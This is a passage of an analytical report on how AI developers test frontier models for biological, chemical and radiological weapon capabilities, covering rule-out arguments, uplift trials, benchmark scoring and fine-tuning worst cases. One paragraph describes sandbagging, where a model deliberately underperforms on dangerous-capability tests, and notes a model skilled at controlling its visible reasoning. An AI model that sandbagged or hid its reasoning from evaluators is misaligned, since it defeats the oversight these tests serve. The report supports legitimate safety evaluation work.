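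Deciding where to spend effort requires much less. If the strongest models are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities, it makes sense for experts to start with them, even if the tests are imperfect and the ranking has exceptions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* took this approach. It concentrated on frontier organisations and did not expect the many others "operating at a lower level of risk" to consider the same range of measures.

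The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter also wanted to concentrate effort. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They worried that the law's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the European Commission to apply the obligations only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A regulator with few technical staff has good reason to narrow the rules this way.

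But deciding to test one model first is not evidence that the others are safe. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to treating it as evidence when it describes a low score in general screening as "sufficient evidence of lower risk". The score may well be evidence that a model poses less risk than the frontier model, but whether that risk is low enough depends on how dangerous the frontier model is. In the example where Large scores 75, a score of 70 for Medium would mean lower risk, but Medium would still need the stronger protections.

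### What changed in 2025

In early 2025, leading companies could still place their best models below the lower threshold. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company's safety advisers determined in April that neither model reached the High level for biological and chemical capability. A company in this position could use the upper-bound argument to clear its weaker models too.

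Anthropic could no longer do this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In the second case, it would apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which covered misuse and theft of the model's weights, and check that the model did not need the stronger ASL-4 protections.

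The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. In an uplift trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that the higher threshold is hard to interpret, because five times 25% is 125%.

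Opus 4 was therefore within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but too close to the limit for the company to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable, since the groups were small and both averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, just above Anthropic's 80% threshold for that test. But it did better than experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern, and every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors.

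Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, saying it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified. They thought a poor score on biological benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because the benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. So as models improve, developers can lose the evidence that their models are safe long before they have convincing evidence of danger.

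The decision left Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model released alongside Opus 4, in the same position as Medium in the second example. Being weaker than Opus 4 didn't show that Sonnet 4 was under the threshold, because Opus 4 might be over it. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 separately and gave it the lighter ASL-2 protections. In the uplift trial, people using an early version of Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those without it, compared with 1.53 times for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Expert red-teamers also found Sonnet 4 similar to the older model and clearly below Opus 4.

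*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of the companies' safety reports, objects that Anthropic did not explain how it reached this verdict, and mostly did not say what its test thresholds meant or which results were decisive. The objection has some force, because Sonnet 4's scores on the two long virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, fell in a middle range. Anthropic would have ruled out the threshold on that test for a score below 50% and counted it as reached for a score above 80%. The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better evidence than the comparison with Opus 4, because Anthropic had already judged the older model fit for the lighter protections. But Sonnet 4 was somewhat more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the older model's result did not automatically mean that Sonnet 4 was fit for them too.

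In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

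Once a company treats its best model as over the lower threshold, it can no longer use that model to show that its smaller ones are below it. It can test the smaller models separately, or give them the same protections without determining whether they cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version of the second approach, in which a new model is acceptable if it performs about as well as a model that specific safeguards have made safe and will have similar safeguards. Because this compares models with their safeguards in place, it fails if the new model's safeguards are weaker or if users can remove them, as they can with open weights.

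At Anthropic and OpenAI, the original rule-out reasoning now applies mainly to the higher threshold. Anthropic ruled that threshold out for Opus 4, partly because the model did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests of creative biology and short computational tasks. In 2026, Anthropic used the same reasoning to rule it out for Sonnet 5.5, based on the result for Opus 5.5. These public conclusions are strongest for biology. In 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk but shared only high-level findings with the company, which did not publish the results.

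Google has continued to clear models by comparing them with models it has already tested. In 2026 it cleared Gemini 3.8 Flash based on its results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had reached none of the tracked or critical capability levels in Google's framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the newer model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the company tracks. Because the two models are nearly equal, the gap between them provides little margin for error. The comparison is sound only if the older model was far enough below those levels to leave room for any capability gains the comparison missed.

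## How close do the tests come to what a model can really do?

A company can conclude that a model is below a capability threshold only if it leaves a large enough margin for abilities its tests missed, and nobody has a reliable way to decide how large that margin should be. Tests can also overstate the risk. A model that answers virology questions better than virologists do may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience.

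### Why a failure proves less than a success

One success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, but a failure shows only that it did not solve it with the testers' prompts, tools and time limit. Testers cannot try every alternative. Zhang quotes a speech to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 in which David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

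Luck adds to the doubt. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts. The chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is

P(all fail) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic gives its models eight attempts at some of its longer biology tasks. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all eight about 6% of the time, so eight straight failures do not rule out a success rate of 30%. After 100 straight failures, testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3%. Even a 3% rate may be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, though they would still have to recognise which one it was. If the prompt is poor, extra attempts only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that prompt.

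Marking rules can also make a model look less capable than it is. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers. The marking software would have treated these clear answers as missing, so the company removed the sign before marking. How refusals are marked matters more. Reflection AI counted them as wrong answers on three of its four knowledge tests, while *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of longer biology tasks for AI agents, leaves refused tasks out. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly, it scores 42% when refusals count as wrong and 60% when they are left out.

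Bad marking can also produce false successes. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic marking can pass designs that would not work biologically and reject some that might.

### How testers draw out more

To rule out that a model had reached a threshold under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company's researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from it with the resources of a realistic attacker. They had to test the model without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. The policy also required informal forecasts of later improvement.

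The elicitation requirement concerns what an attacker could get out of the model, which may be less than its full ability. That limit is sensible for a closed model, which the company can test again, but less so for an open-weight model, because somebody may find a much better elicitation method years after the release. OpenAI therefore went further with gpt-oss and trained it for harmful biology before publishing the weights.

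Removing refusals is the most basic step, but it can also affect how well the model performs. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude Mythos 5.1 meant not to refuse still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks. The company also suspected that some scientific weaknesses were worse in that version than in the model it released. Testers who use such a version may therefore be measuring a slightly less capable model than the released one.

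Tools can raise a score a lot, and testers can measure the effect by varying them. In Dyno Therapeutics' test on harmless virus shells, Anthropic ran each model under five conditions. In one, the model had only its own knowledge. In another, it could use a specialised protein model, and in each of the other three it got a different collection of protein data to train its own. Each run could use up to 24 hours of computing on a powerful chip. Testing under several conditions is much better than producing a single score, because it indicates what an attacker with more resources might gain.

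Testers also have to decide which score to report. An attacker can choose the best model or version available, so an average understates the capability they could use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best model in one comparison scored 21%, while the average across models was 11%. Reporting the highest-scoring version is more cautious, although the highest of many noisy scores will be partly due to luck.

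A model could also underperform on purpose if it recognised a test of dangerous abilities, which testers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, but it also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes sandbagging harder to detect.

These methods raise the measured score, but none of them measures how much ability the tests still miss. The upper-bound argument needs an allowance for that ability, and testers have to guess its size. In February 2026, Anthropic said of Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible", as Zhang notes.

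### When high scores exaggerate the danger

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had near-perfect scores on most of the public sets.

Those scores were hard to interpret. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could just look up the correct instructions. Ho and Berg thought another common question set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, resembled a science quiz. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative because it covers practical problems whose answers are not on the internet.

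The best models score around 60% on that test, so it can still rank models, but its pass mark no longer separates the worrying ones from the rest. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22%, and its leading models passed that mark long ago. Similarly, Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on 200 questions about routine molecular biology, and every one scored at least 43%, against a reference score of 33% for human experts.

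According to Ho and Berg, sceptics of the danger have two main objections to such tests. They argue that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words, and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but thought neither was decisive, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories.

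They also complained that companies reveal too little about their private tests. Some secrecy protects the public, but they saw no such reason to leave out how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities or who did the red-teaming. They suggested that companies might have an incentive to test too lightly, since a worrying result brings extra work and delay.

Anthropic had already conceded part of this in its report on Claude Opus 4, where it said it was unsure how uplift in its tests translated into the real world and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill. The Frontier Model Forum later helped pay for a large laboratory trial. Anthropic has also become somewhat more open. Its report on Mythos 5.1 includes the scale its experts used to rate the model, though outsiders still cannot see the conversations behind those ratings.

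### What happened when people used the models

Three studies measured uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write attack plans for experts to grade. In all three, the comparison group had the internet but no AI model.

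| Study | Participants | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 5.2% finished the core laboratory tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly leading models of mid-2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One unnamed model before its release | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

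In the laboratory trial, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group with models could use several at once, without the filters that normally block hazardous answers.

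Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four with models and five without. Hong and colleagues had expected far more, assuming success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time.

Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for those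 models and users.

The users may not have got the most out of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment can give a model a lot of information. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices struggled to spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also left out other obstacles, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials.

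The computer-based trial had a very different result. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a right answer, not accuracy itself. A person who is right 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose roughly three and a half times.

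On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts using the internet scored 22%. One of the eight sets showed no gain, but both groups had received the key scientific paper for it, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model. Models alone often outscored novices using them, for example by 49% to 25% on a molecular biology test. An uplift trial can therefore understate what a model could do for a user who knew when to trust it.

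The two trials measured different things, but they used models of about the same generation, so comparing their results is still informative. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the difference as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That seems right for novices in 2025.

Gupta and colleagues tested planning for all four kinds of weapon. Some participants wrote a plan with the model, some wrote one without it, and others wrote one without it and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

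Only radiological plans met that standard, and biological plans showed the least uplift. For companies that test mainly biology, a reassuring result may therefore be weak evidence about radiological weapons. This is a particular problem for Anthropic, whose thresholds no longer cover radiological weapons. But the standard was strict and each group had only about 45 people per type of weapon, so the study does not rule out useful help from the model with the other three types. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon's team added protections before the wider release, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the limits.

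The laboratory and computer-based trials tested models far less capable than today's, and evidence on newer models is more limited. In trials Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. There appears to be no published laboratory trial with experts, even though experts could spot a model's mistakes and might gain the most from using it.

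Automation may also make manual skill less of an obstacle. In work for *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. This was only one step, done in a well-equipped laboratory, and is far from a complete weapon, but many novices in the laboratory trial failed at it.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic has since introduced a successor (*Claude Mythos 5.2*), but the earlier decision is still worth examining because Anthropic published much of the evidence and outsiders reviewed it.

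The automated results were not very reassuring. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on the two long virology tasks, both above Anthropic's 80% threshold for notable ability. It also did well on a test in which Dyno supplies RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, and the model must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 beat three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction.

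Anthropic considers such skills necessary but not sufficient for designing novel weapons, so it based its negative conclusion mainly on human judgment. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating in biology was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0. Replacing one person on such a small panel could noticeably change the result.

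A separate exercise is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the highest mark for innovation went to a team without a specialist. This suggests that the model can make up for a lot of missing expertise, but it is weaker evidence that the model could replace one of the few best people in the world, as the threshold requires.

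Anthropic gave several reasons for its conclusion. The model rarely had original ideas, and it accepted a user's framing even when the question was poor. It sometimes misreported what scientific papers had found. It also presented guesses about quantities as facts and proposed plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Anthropic said that better prompts and tools reduced these problems, but that the lack of original ideas and some gaps in knowledge remained.

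The red-teamers mostly worked with an earlier version of the model without refusals. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version and said this modestly reduced its confidence. The difference between versions matters because those weaknesses were the main reason for the negative verdict. However, Anthropic saw similar problems in the released model, so the difference is less likely to have changed the outcome.

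The outside reviewers raised a different problem with the RNA test, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The humans had up to three hours, while the model had two hours for using tools and an allowance of one million tokens. Models often improve on hard tasks when given more resources, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the allowance or publish how the score changes with it.

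Anthropic's own results support the concern. In a second version of the test, the model got 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. All three things changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the extra computing, but the model could clearly do better than its ordinary score.

The reviewers still thought Anthropic was probably right, and that seems fair. Different groups of red-teamers made the same complaint about original ideas. In November, two experts in pandemic science who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI reported a similar weakness, according to Turner. But they were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Their result is weaker evidence of what a skilled team, which is the concern at this threshold, could draw out.

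It is also unclear how far below the threshold Mythos 5.1 was. Anthropic had called its verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable. Biology red-teamers who had tried both models rated the newer one no higher, but *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another outside commentary, argues that it is fair to treat Mythos 5.1 as strictly more capable in dangerous areas. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic was prudent to give both models wider biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5. The uncertainty also makes Mythos 5.1 a poor basis for clearing other models.

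## Can a less capable model be better at hazardous biology?

A less capable model can beat a stronger one on individual tests of hazardous biology, and Anthropic and SecureBio have both published examples. Across large numbers of models, though, hazardous knowledge correlates closely with general ability. Large exceptions are most likely when a developer has trained a model specifically for biology or kept hazardous biology out of its training data.

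### How closely biology follows general ability

Most of the evidence comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice set that Ho and Berg likened to a science quiz. It has questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, but none on radiological or nuclear weapons. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on it with their general ability and found correlations of 0.88 for biology and 0.81 for chemistry, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 no relationship. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a statistical analysis of 100 open-weight models by a nonprofit research institute, produced a similar figure of 0.89 for the three subjects together. (Both sources print these figures as negative numbers, because they give a model a higher score for lacking the knowledge.)

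Correlations this high still leave plenty of exceptions. If both scores follow bell curves, the chance that two models picked at random come in the same order on both is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.89 the chance is 85%, so the generally weaker model knows more hazardous science in about 15% of pairs. At 0.81, the figure for chemistry, it does so in about 20%.

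Developers usually compare models that are much closer in general ability than two models picked at random. If the models' general abilities spread only a third as widely, the same relationship gives a correlation of about 0.55, and the weaker model scores higher on biology in nearly a third of pairs. Some of these reversals are noise, because no test measures general ability or biology ability exactly, so the models' true abilities in the two areas probably match more closely than their scores do.

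Age differences also inflate the correlations. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks on many subjects and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. But it warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so pooling them makes benchmarks appear to agree more than they do for current models. Ai2's sample has a related weakness because it contains no model released after March 2025.

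More practical biology tests show the same general pattern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models with higher overall scores made fewer errors on laboratory protocols. However, models that reason step by step often did better on the protocols than other models with similar overall scores, so two models with the same overall score could differ in how much they would help in a laboratory.

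Even a general biology test can rank models in the wrong order. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) tested models on biological discovery and found that their ranking was stable across subfields, with the GPT-5 series ahead in nearly all of them. This ranking differed from the models' ranking on a textbook biology test. A developer that used the textbook test to decide which model to examine closely might therefore pick the wrong one.

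The easiest questions also no longer help rank models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. A correlation across all questions may hide a different ranking on the hard ones. In chemistry, the top three open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 77% and 78.2% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, too close to rank them. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 62.4%.

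### The results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, shows that two models of similar strength can be ranked inconsistently. Anthropic ran only automated tests, not an uplift trial or expert red-teaming. It skipped the government testing that its larger models had received, because Haiku 4.5 "is not considered a frontier model". It compared Haiku 4.5's scores mainly with those of Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released five months earlier with the lighter ASL-2 protections. Anthropic tested several versions of Haiku 4.5, including some trained not to refuse, and reported the one that scored highest on most tests.

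| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | A larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 | – |
| Working with sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 | – |
| Cloning | 0.45 | 0.49 | – |
| Reading figures | 0.49 | 0.40 | – |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 | – |
| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.85 (Opus 4.1) |
| Second long virology task | 0.17 | 0.58 | – |
| DNA screening, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.97 (Sonnet 4.5) |
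| DNA screening, criterion 4 | 0.50 | – | 0.42 (Sonnet 4.5) |

Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 on three of the eight tests for which the table has both scores. This is roughly the split one would expect from two models of similar ability, and they also scored nearly the same on a hard set of programming problems.

The reversal against Sonnet 4.5 is more interesting because that model was clearly stronger overall and had the stricter ASL-3 protections. Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on one of the five criteria in the test of getting DNA designs past screening, but this is weak evidence that it was really better. It would take about 300 attempts by each model to distinguish a true success rate of 50% from one of 42% with reasonable confidence, and Anthropic published no margin of error for these figures. Anthropic also now plans to drop the test because the automatic marking is unreliable.

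The long virology tasks are better evidence because the gaps are large. Anthropic earlier reported scores of 55% and 63.5% for Sonnet 4 on the two tasks, against 60% and 58% here, so a score can change by about five points when the test is repeated. That variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points in one direction and 41 in the other.

Each long task has one part on designing genetic sequences and another on writing a laboratory protocol, and the published totals match the product of the two parts' scores. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 scored about the same on protocols in both tasks. On sequence design, Sonnet 4 scored 0.70 on the first task and 0.69 on the second, while Haiku 4.5 scored 0.87 and 0.19. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 was "not robustly capable at sequence design tasks".

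That is a reasonable reading, but the low score could also have an incidental cause that an attacker could fix, such as a misunderstood instruction. An expert might have found out which explanation was right by working with the model for an afternoon.

Anthropic decided that the results together ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections. It also ran its tests for the next level up, and Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them. Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, but its description of Haiku 4.5 as "well below" the thresholds in every area is hard to reconcile with a score of 76% on a task where the threshold for concern was 80%. The comparison with Sonnet 4 also had a weakness, because Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 partly by comparing it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each model in such a chain may be slightly more capable than the last, the final one can be much more capable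 than the model that was tested most thoroughly.

These reversals show that a model with a lower general ranking can still do better on some hazardous tasks. They do not establish that Haiku 4.5 was the more dangerous model, because making a biological weapon takes many steps, and a model that is good at one step and poor at another may be less useful than a model that is fairly good at both.

But an attacker can use more than one model. Suppose a project has two steps. Large succeeds at the first 80% of the time and at the second 50% of the time, while Small succeeds at each 60% of the time. Large alone would finish the project 40% of the time and Small alone 36%, so Large is the better model overall. An attacker who used Large for the first step and Small for the second would finish it 48% of the time. Testing only Large would therefore set the limit too low, even though Large was correctly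 ranked first.

### Reversals among the strongest models

Similar exceptions occur at the frontier. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on virology questions, although Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the stronger model. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest of any model up to then. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts have, it scored 53%, below three older OpenAI models: GPT-5.2 (56%), GPT-5.4 (57%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63%).

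The older models' scores counted only the questions they answered, and each had refused about 16% of the test. GPT-5.5 refused about 5%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would fall to 47% and 48%, below GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.2 Pro would be about level with it. Counting refusals as wrong can underrate a model, which may know the answers to questions it refuses, while excluding them can skew the score if those questions are harder or easier than the rest. The problem was worse for Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous pathogens and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

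GPT-5.5 also trailed GPT-5.4 only briefly. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the summer of 2026, the new flagship scored 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, six points higher than its pre-release version in April and above GPT-5.4. A different version of the model or a different test setup may explain the change. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge tests, so the newest flagship mostly led in biology too.

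SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard, along with a "Bio Capabilities Index" that uses the same method as Epoch AI's index of general capability. A model that ranks much higher on the biology index than on the general one would be an obvious candidate for closer testing.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence or how often each DNA letter appears. On the same test, one model may rely on biological understanding and another on this shortcut, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands more biology.

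### Can further training lift a weaker model?

How far specialized training can change the ranking of models depends on why their abilities rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider range of tests and found that a single factor explained only about half of the variation. A smaller second factor separated Anthropic's models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

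Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters for misuse. It would be hard to make a weak model excellent at biology alone if everything depends on one deep ability, whereas a developer or an attacker could improve a separate biology ability without improving the others. Epoch AI takes the distinctive profile of Anthropic's models as weak evidence for separate abilities.

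Developers have had some success with specialisation. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) compared GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialised for the life sciences, with four general models on 750 research tasks written by 173 scientists. GPT-Rosalind came first with 57.6% of the available points, ahead of GPT-5.5. The tasks are ordinary research rather than hazardous work, and OpenAI was also involved in making the test. Still, a developer that tested only its general flagship could miss an advantage like this one. Epoch AI notes that a specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

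OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss is the most direct test of what an attacker might achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from the larger of the model's two versions and trained it further in biology. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker could modify an existing model of this quality but could not build one from scratch.

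The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, because OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on three and one point above it on the fourth, a multiple-choice test of practical know-how. It did better than human experts on long written questions but worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On the written questions, its differences from the three Chinese models could have been due to chance.

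The results were less reassuring in outside tests using four sets of questions from SecureBio, where the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. With special training, the weaker model caught up with a stronger one on these tests but did not clearly overtake it. A developer that uses a stronger model as the limit for a weaker one needs a margin large enough to cover this kind of improvement, or needs to give the stronger model the same training before measuring it.

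Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, which suggests that their training mainly drew out ability gpt-oss already had. OpenAI had trained the model extensively before release, which may have left little room for improvement. A model whose developer had trained it less thoroughly might improve more. The researchers also acknowledge that their specialised data were limited and their tools simple, and that restoring documents removed from the original training data might have helped.

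OpenAI's researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the special training they gave gpt-oss, and say that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. As a result, the comparison that contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss weights may have exaggerated the model's lead. It also could not show which model an attacker would find most useful after training all of them.

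### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model worse at biology without weakening it in general, by removing hazardous material from its training data. Early results seem to conflict. OpenAI filtered hazardous content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general scores would predict, so the halving had no clear effect.

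O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a much stronger effect. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage and 9% from a later one. The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology than the unfiltered ones but performed as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after a model has learned the material, usually fail within several hundred steps.

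The amount of material that remained probably explains much of the difference. Halving a data set still leaves half the material, and models can learn from surprisingly little. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, and accepted losing some harmless documents.

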